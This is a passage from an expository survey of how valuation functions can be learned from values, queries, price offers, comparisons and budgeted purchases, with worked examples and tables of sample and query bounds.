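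The paper uses two measures, supermodular degree and supermodular width. One item depends positively on another if having the second can increase what the first adds to some bundle. The degree is the largest number of items that any one item depends on in this way. The width is the largest number of complements an item can need at once, meaning the size of the largest set T such that some item adds more to some bundle together with all of T than with any proper subset of T. If a shop sells a pen and 20 kinds of paper, and any one kind makes the pen useful, the degree is 20 but the width is 1.

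The width is never larger than the degree, and both are zero exactly when the valuation is submodular. A collector who gets a bonus only for a complete set of 30 pieces has a width of 29. Both measures are at most n − 1 for any valuation of n items, so limits on them can range from requiring diminishing returns to imposing no restriction.

Zhang extends Balcan and Harvey's result for product distributions to valuations of width d, again assuming that no item adds more than 1 and that the smallest non-zero value is 1. The values still cluster around the median, but the typical spread is up to d + 1 times as large. If the average value is large, predicting the same value for every bundle achieves an approximation factor of 20. Otherwise the factor is of order (d + 1)²·log(1/ε), where ε is again the share of bundles that may get bad predictions.

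The number of samples grows much faster than the factor. With 50 items, the formula in the theorem gives these totals for good predictions on 95% of bundles with 99% confidence:

| Width d | (d + 1)² | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 8.6 million |
| 2 | 9 | 639 million |
| 3 | 16 | 43 billion |

The learner uses almost all of these samples to find out which bundles are worthless. With diminishing returns, two worthless bundles are also worthless together, but without them, a pen and a sheet of paper may each be worthless alone and valuable together. Zhang proves that a bundle is worthless exactly when every part of it with at most d + 1 items is worthless. The learner therefore lists every set of at most d + 1 items it has seen inside a worthless bundle, and there can be about n^(d+1) of these sets.

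No algorithm can avoid this sample requirement. Suppose that bundles of d or fewer items are worth 0, and each bundle of d + 1 items is worth 0 or 1, decided by a coin flip. A larger bundle is worth 1 if it contains a bundle of d + 1 items that is worth 1. If the average bundle has d + 1 items, each sample reveals only a few coin flips, so the learner needs at least about n^(d+0.99) samples. Allowing a looser approximation factor doesn't help, because the learner must still predict exactly 0 for a worthless bundle. If every non-empty bundle is worth something, or the average value is large, 10n²·log(1/δ) samples are enough for any width, which is about 115,000 for 50 items and δ = 0.01.

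Zhang also ran simulations with 1,000 items, where each item entered a bundle with probability 1/2. There is no known efficient way to generate valuations of a given width, so the simulations used a related measure. Under this measure, a valuation consists of several lists of bonuses for complete sets of items, and a bundle is worth the highest total it earns from any one list. Even when a bonus could require up to 16 items, most bundles were worth between 6 and 14, a factor of about 2.3. Zhang infers that real valuations are likely to cluster too. But the simulated valuations were random, with 100 non-overlapping sets in each list, which makes clustering more likely. If a customer needs one particular item before anything else is useful, their values for bundles would form two separate clusters, one at zero.

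To prove that a customer's valuation has complementarity between two items, a shop needs the customer's values for some bundle alone, with each of the two items added separately, and with both added. Random records almost never include all four values, so the shop would have to choose which bundles to ask about. Among a million random bundles from 50 items, the chance that even two differ by exactly one item is only about 2%.

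## Does asking chosen questions work better than observing random bundles?

Chosen questions can work much better when the customer has simple tastes. But in the worst case, no learner can use them to approximate a submodular valuation on every bundle within a factor much smaller than √n.

A value query asks what one particular bundle is worth. In the model of Goemans and colleagues, the learner may ask polynomially many value queries, and it can choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. It must then produce a function f with

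f(S) ≤ v(S) ≤ α·f(S) for every bundle S.

The learner has more control than in the PMAC model, but its goal is harder because even one bad prediction among the 2^n bundles counts as failure.

The example of the traveller who needs a plane ticket, a hotel room and a rental car shows how much choosing questions can help. If there are 1,000 items, the learner can ask for the value of each one alone and predict that a bundle is worth as much as its best item. This prediction is never too high, and it is at most a factor of 3 too low because at most three items count in any bundle. With random bundles, the learner in the earlier calculation needed about 100,000 samples to get a slightly worse factor, which held on only 95% of bundles.

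Balcan and colleagues show that n such queries are enough to estimate the value of every bundle within a factor of R if the valuation is OXS with at most R parts, OXS with at most R items per part, or XOS with at most R clauses. For an XOS valuation v, the learner estimates the value of a bundle S by adding up the values of its single items and dividing by R. Each single-item value comes from one of the R clauses, and no clause gives S more than v(S), so the sum is at most R·v(S). The sum is also at least v(S) because v is subadditive, so the estimate is between v(S)/R and v(S).

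### A bundle that queries almost never find

Goemans and colleagues give a deterministic algorithm for general submodular valuations that uses polynomially many value queries. It approximates the ellipsoid described in the section on XOS valuations by repeatedly solving a convex optimisation problem. *Sketching Stochastic Valuation Functions*, by Vojnović and Wang, gives the algorithm's approximation factor as O(√n·log n) and states that no algorithm can achieve a factor better than order √n/log n.

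The proof of the limit uses two valuations that almost always give the same answers. Suppose there are 10,000 items, and R is a secret set of 200 of them. Write |S \ R| for the number of items in S that are not in R, and let

- g(S) = min( |S|, 200 )
- g_R(S) = min( |S|, 20 + |S \ R|, 200 ).

Under g, the customer values each item at 1, up to 200 items. The same is true under g_R, except that at most 20 items from R count. The set R is worth 200 under g and 20 under g_R.

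A query about 200 items gets different answers only if at least 21 of them are in R. If R is random, the query contains four items from R on average, and the probability of 21 or more is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A smaller bundle is even less likely to contain 21. In a larger bundle, other items can replace the ones that don't count, so each item beyond 200 raises the required number by one. So no query is more likely to get different answers than one about 200 items.

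Choosing later queries in response to earlier answers doesn't help, because the learner gets no information about R as long as every answer matches g. By the union bound, a million queries reveal a difference with probability at most 0.045%. If they reveal none, the learner makes the same prediction for R in both cases. That prediction must be at most 20 and at least 200/α, so α is at least 10.

In the general construction, R has x√n/5 items, of which at most x²/5 count, so the two values of R differ by a factor of √n/x. The example uses x = 10. If x² grows faster than log n, the chance that a query detects the difference becomes too small for any polynomial number of queries to make detection likely.

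Balcan and colleagues show that both valuations are OXS, the narrowest class in the chain. In the example, g combines 200 unit-demand valuations that each assign every item a value of 1. For g_R, 20 of these are unchanged, and the other 180 assign 1 only to items outside R. Other researchers had used the same construction to prove limits on minimising submodular costs, so those limits also hold for OXS costs.

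This limit applies even to simple tastes, whereas the lack of compact descriptions for gross substitutes comes from complicated ones. A list of the 200 items in R describes g_R exactly, but the learner can't find it. A PMAC learner avoids this problem, because if D often produces bundles with many items from R, it sees their low values in the sample, and if D rarely does, mistakes on those bundles hardly matter. With unlimited computing time, it can therefore predict OXS valuations within any constant factor above 1, while a learner that must be right everywhere can't do much better than a factor of √n.

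### What a demand query adds

A similar hidden set appears in Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*. They study a platform that divides a fixed budget among creators, who each decide whether to take part. Suppose that there are 10,000 creators, that taking part costs each of them 1, and that the budget is 100. With simplified numbers, the platform's valuation might be

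v₀(S) = max( min(|S|, 10), |S|/10 ),

so that any group of 10 to 100 creators is worth 10. Alternatively, there may be a secret team T of 100 creators who work especially well together. A group S is then worth the larger of v₀(S) and the number of team members it contains.

Both valuations are XOS. The platform could afford the whole team, which is worth 100. But if T is random, each value query has at most about a one in 100 million chance of distinguishing the two valuations. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that for XOS valuations and any constant ε > 0, no payment rule that uses polynomially many value queries can guarantee that the creators' equilibrium choices are worth within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the best affordable group. If the valuation is submodular and each creator's cost is small compared with the budget, paying creators according to their marginal contributions achieves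 a factor close to 2.

A demand query sets a price for every item and asks which bundle the agent would buy. At a price of 0.5 per creator, the platform would choose exactly the team T, for a surplus of 100 − 50 = 50. Adding anyone else costs 0.5 and gains nothing, and leaving out a member saves 0.5 but loses 1. Groups that rely on v₀ give a surplus of at most 5. So one demand query finds a team that a million value queries would miss with a probability of at least 99%.

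The difference is that a value query checks one bundle, while the answer to a demand query depends on all 2^n of them. The agent has to do this search. For an agent who knows her XOS clauses, it is easy if there are few of them: for each clause, she picks the items with a weight above their price, and then she chooses the clause with the largest surplus. For other agents it may be very hard. (An offer to sell one bundle at one price is a much weaker kind of demand query.)

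For subadditive valuations, value queries alone give only weak guarantees. A learner that asks only for the value of each single item can guarantee a factor of n, the number of items, by predicting that a bundle is worth as much as its best item. According to Vojnović and Wang, Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm with polynomially many value queries can guarantee a factor below n^(1 − ε), for any constant ε > 0. They could find a sketch with a factor of Õ(√n) by using demand queries.

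Demand queries don't help in the same way with gross substitutes valuations. The greedy procedure from the section on gross substitutes finds a best bundle by looking up at most about n²/2 values, so a learner can answer any demand query itself with that many value queries. The limit of about √n for OXS valuations therefore also applies to learners that use demand queries.

### Building a sketch from disjoint bundles

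The sketching algorithms of Goemans et al. and Badanidiyuru et al. use ellipsoids. In *Faster and Simpler Sketches of Valuation Functions*, Cohavi and Dobzinski replace the ellipsoids with a simple argument about overlapping bundles. The argument is easiest to follow for XOS valuations in which every clause gives each item a weight of 0 or 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 items, and the learner wants to recognise bundles worth 400. It collects non-overlapping bundles, each containing 200 items and worth 200 in total, until it can find no more. There can be at most 50 of these. It then predicts that the value of a new bundle S is the largest number of items S shares with any one of the collected bundles.

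This prediction is never too high, because for each collected bundle, some clause gives weight 1 to all its items, including those it shares with S. The prediction can be too low, but only by a limited factor. Suppose S is worth 400. Then some clause gives weight 1 to 400 items in S. At least 200 of these must be in the collected bundles, since otherwise more than 200 would be left over and the learner could have made another bundle from them. There are at most 50 collected bundles, so at least one contains four or more of these items. The prediction is therefore at least 4, which is below the true value by at most a factor of 100.

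For bundles worth k, the same argument gives a factor of 4n/k. This is poor when k is small, but the learner can then predict 1 for any bundle that contains an item worth 1, which is off by a factor of at most k. The learner repeats the procedure for every k and uses the highest prediction. The two factors are equal when k = 2√n, so the prediction is never off by more than a factor of 2√n, or 200 in this example. The ellipsoid gives a better factor, 100, but this argument uses no geometry.

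The method extends to other weights by grouping items whose weights are within a factor of two of each other, at the cost of some logarithmic factors. The learner must also be able to find valuable bundles of limited size among the items it hasn't used, and how it does this depends on the valuation:

- For a matroid rank function, it adds items one at a time. It asks whether the remaining items would add anything as a group, and if so, it keeps halving the group until it finds a single item that adds 1. With 10,000 items this takes about 14 halvings. The whole sketch uses O(n·log² n) value queries.
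- For a submodular valuation, a fast approximate version of the greedy method finds each bundle with about n value queries. There are about √n bundles to find at each scale, so the total is O(n^(3/2)·log³ n). Cohavi and Dobzinski don't know whether about n queries would be enough.
- For a subadditive valuation, the learner needs demand queries. About log n of them find a bundle worth at least half as much as the best one of the required size. The total is O(√n·log³ n) demand queries and O(n) value queries.

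The table compares the guarantees for approximating a valuation on every bundle, leaving out constants.

| Valuations | Queries | Factor achieved | No algorithm can do better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| OXS, gross substitutes, submodular | value | √n·log n | √n/log n |
| XOS | value | n | √n/log n |
| Subadditive | value | n | n^(1 − ε), if deterministic |
| Subadditive | value and demand | √n·log³ n | √n |

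Better sketches are possible if the valuation has more structure and the sketch only has to cover small bundles. Vojnović and Wang consider valuations such as the expected performance of a team's best member, where each person's performance is random and independent of the others'. For many of these valuations, they replace each person's distribution with one that has only about k·log k possible values. The simpler distributions approximate the value of every team of up to k people within a constant factor. However, the method starts from the individual distributions, which a learner with only value queries would not have.

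### Valuations that queries can learn exactly

Some classes with short descriptions can be learned exactly. The earlier customer who wants any 5 of 100 equally good items has an XOS valuation with more than 75 million clauses. But a learner that knows she adds up the values of her best k items can find k with 101 value queries, one for each item and one for all of them together.

In *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries*, Goldberg, Lock and Marmolejo-Cossío (2022) study strong substitutes demand, which extends gross substitutes to goods that come in several identical copies. They want to help bidders in the product-mix auction, which the Bank of England has used since 2011 to lend to commercial banks. The goods in this auction are loans secured against different kinds of collateral.

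Bidders in this auction describe their demand with a list of bids. Each bid names a quantity and an offer for each good. The bidder buys that quantity of the good whose price is furthest below its offer, or nothing if every price is above the offer. A bid for one unit therefore represents the demand of a unit-demand buyer. Goldberg and colleagues think many bidders would find it easier to say what they would buy at given prices than to write such a list, so their algorithms build the list from demand queries.

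Suppose a buyer's list has a single bid of 700 for good 1 and 450 for good 2, and the learner knows that offers are whole numbers below 1,024. The learner can set the price of good 2 at 1,024, so that the buyer never chooses it, and try different prices for good 1. By halving the range each time, it finds the 700 in ten queries, and it can find the 450 the same way in ten more. In general, learning B positive bids takes at least about B·log M queries, where M is the largest offer. Goldberg and colleagues give an algorithm for positive bids whose number of queries grows only linearly with the length of the list.

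Some strong substitutes demands also require negative bids, which cancel part of the demand from positive ones. Goldberg and colleagues arrange positive and negative bids that together change the buyer's demand only within a small region of prices, so the learner can't detect them unless it asks about prices in that region. The number of queries then grows as B·log M + B^n for a fixed number n of goods. For 20 bids and five goods, B^n is 3.2 million.

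The result for positive bids does not contradict the √n limit. g_R also has a short list of positive bids, but it has only one copy of each item. Its list has 180 bids that each offer 1 for any item outside R, and 20 that each offer 1 for any item at all. If there were 200 copies of each item, the learner could offer one item at 0.5 and make all the others too expensive. The customer would buy 200 copies of an item outside R but only 20 copies of an item in R, so 10,000 queries would reveal all of R. With only one copy, she buys it whether or not it is in R.

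### Choosing a few questions well

Even n queries may be too many if each answer requires retraining a machine-learning model. Černý and colleagues therefore ask which few bundles a learner should query to most reduce its total absolute error. They assume the learner already has the value of each single item and of all the items together.

For every other bundle S, they calculate the highest and lowest values that are consistent with the known ones. If the valuation is subadditive and never falls when an item is added, these upper and lower completions are as follows:

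- The upper completion of S is the smallest total value of any known bundles that together cover S.
- The lower completion of S is the larger of two numbers. One is the highest known value of any bundle inside S. The other is the largest result of taking a known bundle X that contains S and subtracting the upper completion of the rest of X from v(X).

Suppose there are four items, a, b, c and d. Each is worth 10 alone, and all four together are worth 24. Any pair could be worth between 10 and 20. Any three items could be worth between 14 and 24, because the missing item accounts for at most 10 of the 24. There are six pairs and four triples, each with a gap of 10, so the total uncertainty is 100.

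If the learner asks about {a, b} and the answer is 12, the gap for that pair disappears. The other pair, {c, d}, must then be worth at least 24 − 12 = 12, and the triples {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} can be worth at most 12 + 10 = 22. Together, these changes reduce the total to 84. If the answer were 14, none of the other gaps would change, and the total would fall only to 90. Because the benefit of a question depends on the answer, Černý and colleagues assume the learner knows the probability distribution of the valuation and can minimise the expected total.

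Narrower classes give smaller gaps. If all six pairs were worth 12, a subadditive customer could value {a, b, c} at anything from 14 to 22, but an XOS customer would have to value it at exactly 18. Taking half of each of its three pairs covers every item once, so the value is at most 18. The clause that gives all four items 24 can give no pair more than 12, so it must give each item 6, which makes any three items worth at least 18.

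Černý and colleagues compared four ways of choosing bundles, on random valuations with five or ten items:

- **Random:** choose bundles uniformly at random.
- **Optimal:** try every possible set of questions and pick the one with the lowest expected total.
- **Greedy:** repeatedly add the question that lowers the expected total the most.
- **Reinforcement learning:** train a neural network to choose each question based on the earlier answers.

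The random functions were XOS valuations with six clauses, coverage functions, and submodular functions that decrease as items are added. With five items, the greedy method did almost as well as the optimal one and took a minute instead of 43 hours. Reinforcement learning did slightly better than greedy, and sometimes better than the optimal method, which has to choose all its questions in advance. With ten items, reinforcement learning did worse than greedy, probably because there were too many possible questions to learn from. The optimal method was not feasible for ten items, and Černý and colleagues estimate that even six would take over 100 years.

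Random questions also did reasonably well, so these valuations may be fairly easy to learn. The greedy method had its largest advantage on the decreasing functions, which are not valuations in the usual sense.

They also compared the greedy method with the sketching algorithm of Cohavi and Dobzinski, using the same number of queries. The table shows the largest ratio between the highest possible value of any bundle and the estimate, so smaller numbers are better. The middle column keeps the sketching algorithm's queries but uses the lower completion as the estimate. In the "budget" valuations, a bundle is worth the number of items it contains, up to a random limit.

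| Valuations | Items | Average number of queries | Sketch | Completions, same queries | Completions, greedy queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5 | 10.6 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.44 |
| Coverage | 10 | 42.4 | 2.28 | 2.24 | 2.23 |
| Budget | 5 | 3.7 | 2.58 | 2.02 | 1.88 |
| Budget | 10 | 8.9 | 5.18 | 3.33 | 2.90 |

For coverage functions with ten items, choosing questions greedily made almost no difference. For budget valuations the improvement was much larger, but most of it came from using the completions rather than from asking better questions. Budget valuations are also easy for a learner that knows their form, because the value of all the items together equals the budget limit.

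The main obstacle to using this method in a shop is computing time. Calculating all the gaps for n items takes about 2^(2n) steps, which is about a million for ten items and a trillion for 20. The greedy method repeats this calculation for every candidate question, and took 20 hours with ten items.

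## What can be learned when only choices are observed?

A shop's records show what customers bought or refused at certain prices, but almost never what the goods were worth to them. A learner can still predict values from yes-or-no purchase decisions about as accurately as from the values themselves, but it needs many more observations. Other choices are less informative because a customer who only compares bundles, or who always spends a fixed budget, never reveals how much money a bundle is worth to her.

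### Offering a bundle at one price

Balcan and colleagues introduced a model in which each bundle S still comes from the distribution D, but the learner sets a price q for it and sees only whether the customer buys. She buys if q is at most v(S). The goal is the same as in PMAC learning, and the lower bounds also apply, because a learner that knew v(S) could work out whether she would buy at any price.

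If a customer buys a package for $50, we learn only that it is worth at least $50 to her. Balcan and colleagues therefore draw the price q at random from a geometric grid, where each price is a fixed percentage above the one before. If values are whole numbers of dollars up to H = 1,000 and the steps are 10%, the grid has 74 prices, from $1 to about $1,051.

The learner feeds the answers into the separating-plane algorithm for XOS valuations. With known values, that algorithm looked for a plane whose height h(S) was between v(S)² and about n·v(S)². Now the price takes the place of the value:

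- If the customer buys S at price q, h(S) must be at least q².
- If she refuses, h(S) must be below n·q².

A plane that meets these conditions always exists. By the ellipsoid argument, some additive function c satisfies c(S) ≤ v(S)² ≤ n·c(S). The plane with height n·c(S) meets the conditions because n·c(S) ≥ v(S)² ≥ q² after a purchase, and n·c(S) ≤ n·v(S)² < n·q² after a refusal. After finding a plane that fits the answers, the learner predicts f(S) = √(h(S)/n)/1.1.

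Take the tent and lamp from the outdoor shop, which sells four items, and suppose the package is worth $200 to the customer. These are four of the offers she might get:

| Price | Answer | Condition on h(S) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | buys | at least 2,500 |
| $189 | buys | at least 35,700 |
| $208 | refuses | below 173,000 |
| $790 | refuses | below 2.5 million |

The offers at $50 and $790 hardly restrict the plane. If the plane meets the conditions from $189 and $208, two neighbouring offers on the grid, the prediction is between $86 and $189, so the true value is at most 2.33 times the prediction. With exact values, the factor would have been about 2.

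The learner doesn't have to make both of these offers for every bundle. If its prediction for a bundle is above the true value, then h(S) is above n·(1.1·v(S))², so an offer at the grid price just above v(S) would be refused, which would contradict the plane. If the prediction is too low by a factor of more than 1.1²·√n, an offer at the grid price just below v(S) would be accepted, which would also contradict the plane. Each of these prices comes up with probability 1/74. So if the plane contradicts the responses to at most a share ε/74 of random offers, its predictions are bad on at most a share ε of bundles.

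The learner therefore needs about 74 times as many samples, and somewhat more because of a logarithmic factor. The number of prices in the grid grows with log H, so values up to a million dollars would require 146 prices. In general, about n·log H/(ηε) offers are enough for a factor of (1 + η)√n, up to further logarithmic factors. Balcan and colleagues describe the increase as small, which is true compared with H, but it raises the earlier estimate for a shop with 50 items from 660,000 samples to roughly 64 million offers.

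If the shop can make several offers for the same bundle, random prices take more offers than necessary. Repeated halving finds the right step on a 74-price grid within seven offers, which would bring the total down to about 4.6 million. A shop that wants to keep its usual prices can experiment on only a share s of its sales. According to Balcan and colleagues, this raises the number of samples by a factor of at most about (log H·log log H)/s.

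If the learner can choose the bundles too, it can find each item's value to within a factor of 2 by offering the item on its own at $1, $2, $4 and so on. The results from the previous section that rely only on single-item values then still hold, with a factor of 2R in place of R. For the traveller who needs a ticket, a room and a car, with 1,000 items worth up to $1,000 each, at most 11,000 offers would be enough to estimate every bundle's value to within a factor of 6.

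### Comparing two bundles

People often find it easier to say which of two bundles they prefer than to put a price on either. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) studies a learner that draws random bundles and can ask which of any two of them a customer values more. The learner must then predict her answers for new pairs.

The guarantee covers only pairs whose values are far enough apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner produces a predictor for which

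Pr over new S and S′ from D [ α·v(S) ≤ v(S′), but the predictor ranks S above S′ ] ≤ ε.

For an XOS customer and 100 items, α is about 10. The predictor must usually be right when it compares a $20 bundle with a $250 bundle, but it may be wrong every time it compares a $20 bundle with a $150 bundle. The table gives the gap α for each class, omitting constants, and the number of sampled bundles, omitting constants and logarithms.

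| Valuations | Gap α achieved | No algorithm can do better than | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | √n·log n | √n/log n | n/ε³ |
| XOS | √n | √n/log n | n/ε³ |
| Submodular | √n | n^(1/3)/log n | n/ε³ |
| XOS with R clauses | R^η, for any η > 0 | – | n^(1/η)/ε³ |
| Coverage | 1 + ε | – | n³/ε⁵ |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | n/ε³ |

These are essentially the factors for learning from values, and the reason is the same additive function c. If v(S′) is more than √n times v(S), then

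n·c(S′) ≥ v(S′)² > n·v(S)² ≥ n·c(S),

so c also ranks S′ above S. The difficulty is that the learner never sees a value, so it doesn't know which pairs are that far apart and should constrain c. Balcan, Vitercik and White solve this with a set of reference bundles, which they call landmarks:

1. Draw about (2/ε)·log(1/(εδ)) landmarks and sort them by asking for comparisons.
2. For every two landmarks, try to find an additive function and a threshold that separate the sampled bundles worth less than the lower landmark from those worth more than the higher one.
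3. Keep the landmark pairs for which this works. Discard any pair whose range contains a narrower successful pair.
4. For two new bundles, look for a remaining function that puts one below its threshold and the other above, and predict that the one above is worth more.

The search in step 2 always succeeds if the two landmarks are more than a factor of α apart, but may fail otherwise. Step 3 is necessary because a function for a wide pair gives no reliable information about two bundles that both lie between its landmarks.

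The method can fail if two bundles differ in value by more than α but no two landmarks between them do, though such pairs are rare. If the range of values is divided into 1/ε slots, each containing a share ε of bundles, enough landmarks will put at least one in every slot. The problem then arises only when the two bundles' slots are almost exactly α apart. Each slot has about one other slot at that distance, so the problem affects only a share of order ε of all pairs.

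With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, there are about 304 landmarks and 46,000 pairs of them. Nine comparisons are enough to place each further bundle among the landmarks. However, all the additive functions have to be accurate at once, and for 50 items the proof's formula requires more than a billion sampled bundles, ignoring its constant. A more careful proof might show that far fewer are enough.

The guarantee is also trivial to meet when most bundles have similar values. In the earlier example of a submodular customer whose median bundle was worth 2,500, almost no two bundles differ in value by a factor of 1.3, so random guessing would meet the requirement. For XOS and submodular valuations with values between 0 and 1, Balcan, Vitercik and White also give a version that covers pairs whose values differ by at least a fixed amount. This version requires every bundle to be equally likely to be drawn,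 and the exponent of n in the required sample size grows as the fixed amount shrinks.

The lower bound for submodular valuations uses Balcan and Harvey's coin-flip matroids, so it again holds for gross substitutes. In half of all pairs of unseen bundles, one bundle has a low value and the other has a high value, and the learner can only guess which is which.

### Why comparisons never reveal the scale

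If a customer's value for every bundle doubles, she still gives the same answers when asked which of two bundles she prefers. So even if a shop knew how she ranked all 2^n bundles, it couldn't set prices from that ranking alone.

Comparisons don't determine the ratios between values, even once the units are fixed. Suppose one customer values a tent at $100, a lamp at $36 and both together at $136. Another customer's value for every bundle is the square root of the first customer's, so the tent is worth $10, the lamp $6 and both about $11.66. The two customers rank all bundles identically, and both have diminishing returns. But adding the lamp to the tent raises the first customer's value by 36% and the second's by only 17%, so the shop can't tell from comparisons whether a discount on the package would make sense. It also can't tell which pairs the learner's guarantee covers, because the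 tent is worth 2.8 times as much as the lamp to the first customer and 1.7 times as much to the second.

One way to fix the scale is to include money in a comparison. If the customer would rather have the tent than $80 in cash, it is worth at least $80 to her, just as if she had bought it for $80.

### Buying on a budget

Economists have studied choices at posted prices since Paul Samuelson's work on "revealed preference" in the 1930s. In the usual model, goods are divisible and each has a price. A buyer has a fixed budget, with no other use for the money, and chooses how much of each good to buy to maximise a utility function over quantities.

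Suppose a buyer spends $4 on two packets of tea and one of coffee on a day when tea costs $1 and coffee $2. The next day the prices are reversed, and she spends $4 on one packet of tea and two of coffee. Each purchase would have cost $5 on the other day, more than she spent, so she never turned one down for the other, and her choices are consistent. If she had swapped the two purchases, each would have cost her $5 when she could have had the other for $4. No utility function that increases with every good could explain those choices.

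Afriat's theorem, from 1967, gives the general condition. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets it out as follows. If the buyer chose quantities x_k at prices p_k on day k, some increasing utility function explains all the purchases if and only if there are numbers u_k and λ_k > 0 such that

u_s ≤ u_k + λ_k·p_k·(x_s − x_k) for all days k and s.

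Here u_k is the utility of the purchase on day k, and λ_k is the utility of one more dollar that day. A utility function that explains the data is then

U(x) = the minimum over k of u_k + λ_k·p_k·(x − x_k).

In the consistent example, u₁ = u₂ = 4 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the condition. With t packets of tea and c of coffee, this gives U = min(t + 2c, 2t + c), which rates the two purchases equally. Raising u₂ to 5 still satisfies the condition but makes the second purchase better. By symmetry, raising u₁ to 5 instead also satisfies it and makes the first purchase better. So the data don't determine which of her own purchases the buyer prefers.

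Krishnamurthy concludes that a single best estimate of the utility function is not useful and that one should work with the whole set of functions that fit. The function U in the theorem is also always concave, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Any finite record of such purchases that fits some increasing utility function therefore also fits a concave one, so no such record can show that a buyer lacks diminishing returns.

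### Why explaining purchases is easier than predicting them

Afriat's method always finds a utility function that explains consistent purchases, but that function may predict new purchases badly. In 2006, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra asked when prediction is possible. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) reports that Beigman and Vohra proved that no finite number of observations can guarantee useful predictions for every distribution of prices and budgets if the learner assumes only that utility is increasing. Assuming concavity as well doesn't help, as one would expect from Afriat's theorem.

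Suppose tea and coffee always cost $10 a kilo each, and a buyer's budget varies between $50 and $51. She might spend everything on tea at $50.00, everything on coffee at $50.01, and switch between them in any pattern as her budget rises. Her purchases are always consistent, because she could not have afforded any purchase she made with a larger budget when she had a smaller one. After a thousand observations at different budgets, her choice at a new budget could still be all tea or all coffee.

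Beigman and Vohra also showed that learning becomes possible if purchases can't jump like this. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) states the condition as a known limit L on how fast purchases change with income. The number of observations needed is then polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the average squared error of the predicted quantities. The limit seems a mild assumption for groceries, but less so for someone saving up for a car.

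### Utilities with a simple form

Zadimoghaddam and Roth obtain explicit sample sizes for linear utility, where each unit of a good is always worth the same amount. Such a buyer buys all that is available of the good with the most value per dollar, then moves on to the next best until her money runs out. If coffee costs twice as much as tea and she buys coffee first, a unit of coffee must be worth at least twice as much to her as a unit of tea. If she buys tea first when coffee costs three times as much, coffee is worth at most three times as much to her. The learner can then predict which she will buy first whenever coffee costs less than twice as much as tea or more than three times as much.

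Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound of this kind for every pair of goods. There are about n² pairs, and each can be allowed to cause errors on only about ε/n² of new purchases, so the algorithm uses about n²·log(n²/ε)/ε observations. Zadimoghaddam and Roth extend the method to utilities in which each good has its own diminishing returns. They left open whether the n² factor was necessary for linear utility.

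Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) prove in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* that the number of observations needed is only of order n/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Their learner looks for a single list of n weights under which every observed purchase beats all the alternatives the buyer could have chosen by at least 1, rather than bounding each ratio separately. Among the lists that do this, it picks the one with the smallest length as a vector, a standard method called a support vector machine. There can be exponentially many alternatives, but the learner only has to check the second-best bundle for each observation, which it can find in time proportional to n. For 50 goods, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formulas give about 3,100 observations instead of 541,000, ignoring constants.

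Balcan, Daniely and colleagues also consider three other forms of utility that economists often use:

- In **piecewise-linear** utility, the value of another unit of a good falls in up to k steps as the buyer gets more of it.
- In **Leontief** utility, the buyer needs goods in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe.
- **CES** utility has a parameter ρ that sets how easily goods replace each other. It ranges from linear utility at ρ = 1 to Leontief utility as ρ falls without limit.

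The table compares the number of observations needed to learn from purchases with the number needed to learn from utility values. It leaves out logarithmic factors, and b is the number of bits in each parameter.

| Utility | Purchases, random prices | Purchases, chosen prices | Values, random bundles | Values, chosen bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n/ε | bn | n/ε | n |
| Piecewise-linear | kn/ε, if step lengths are known | bkn | unknown | bkn |
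| CES | n/ε, if ρ is known | constant | n/ε, if ρ is known | n |
| Leontief | constant | constant | n/ε | n |

Surprisingly, purchases can be more informative than values. A baker who uses two eggs for every cup of flour will buy them in that proportion whatever they cost, so one purchase reveals the recipe. The value of a given pile of eggs and flour shows only how many cakes the scarcer ingredient allows. Similarly, if a CES buyer purchases some but not all of the available amounts x_i and x_j of two goods, the ratio of their weights is

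a_i/a_j = (p_i/p_j)·(x_i/x_j)^(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 1/2 and equal prices, a buyer who chooses four times as much tea as coffee gives tea twice the weight. The learner can infer this from the purchase because the buyer has already compared all the affordable bundles.

These results depend heavily on the assumed form, though Balcan, Daniely and colleagues show that some departures from it matter little. If a buyer follows a linear utility function only most of the time, a learner can still get within ε of the error rate of the best linear predictor. The sample sizes for purchases at random prices also suffice for indivisible goods and quantity discounts, but the algorithms may then be slow.

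### Identification and learnability

If two valuations lead to the same choices in every situation the learner could observe, no amount of data can distinguish them. Economists call this a failure of identification. In a failure of learnability, by contrast, enough choices would distinguish the valuations, but the learner would need too many of them.

| Observations | What unlimited data would determine | What a feasible sample allows |
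|---|---|---|
| Values of bundles, XOS valuation | Everything | Predictions within a factor of about √n |
| Comparisons, additive valuation | The ranking of bundles, but not the scale | Accurate predictions of comparisons |
| Purchases on a budget, linear utility | The ratios between the goods' values | Accurate predictions of purchases |
| Purchases on a budget, any concave utility | The ranking of bundles, under mild conditions | No general guarantee |

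The last row combines Beigman and Vohra's result with a theorem that Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1977. As Gauthier and colleagues describe the theorem, any preference that fits the data converges to the buyer's true preference as the number of observations grows. But without a limit on how fast purchases change with income, nobody can say in advance how many observations this will take.

If the data don't identify the valuation, the learner needs another kind of question, such as whether the agent would accept a purchase offer in dollars. If the valuation is identified but not learnable, the learner needs a narrower class of valuations, better-chosen questions or a less demanding goal.

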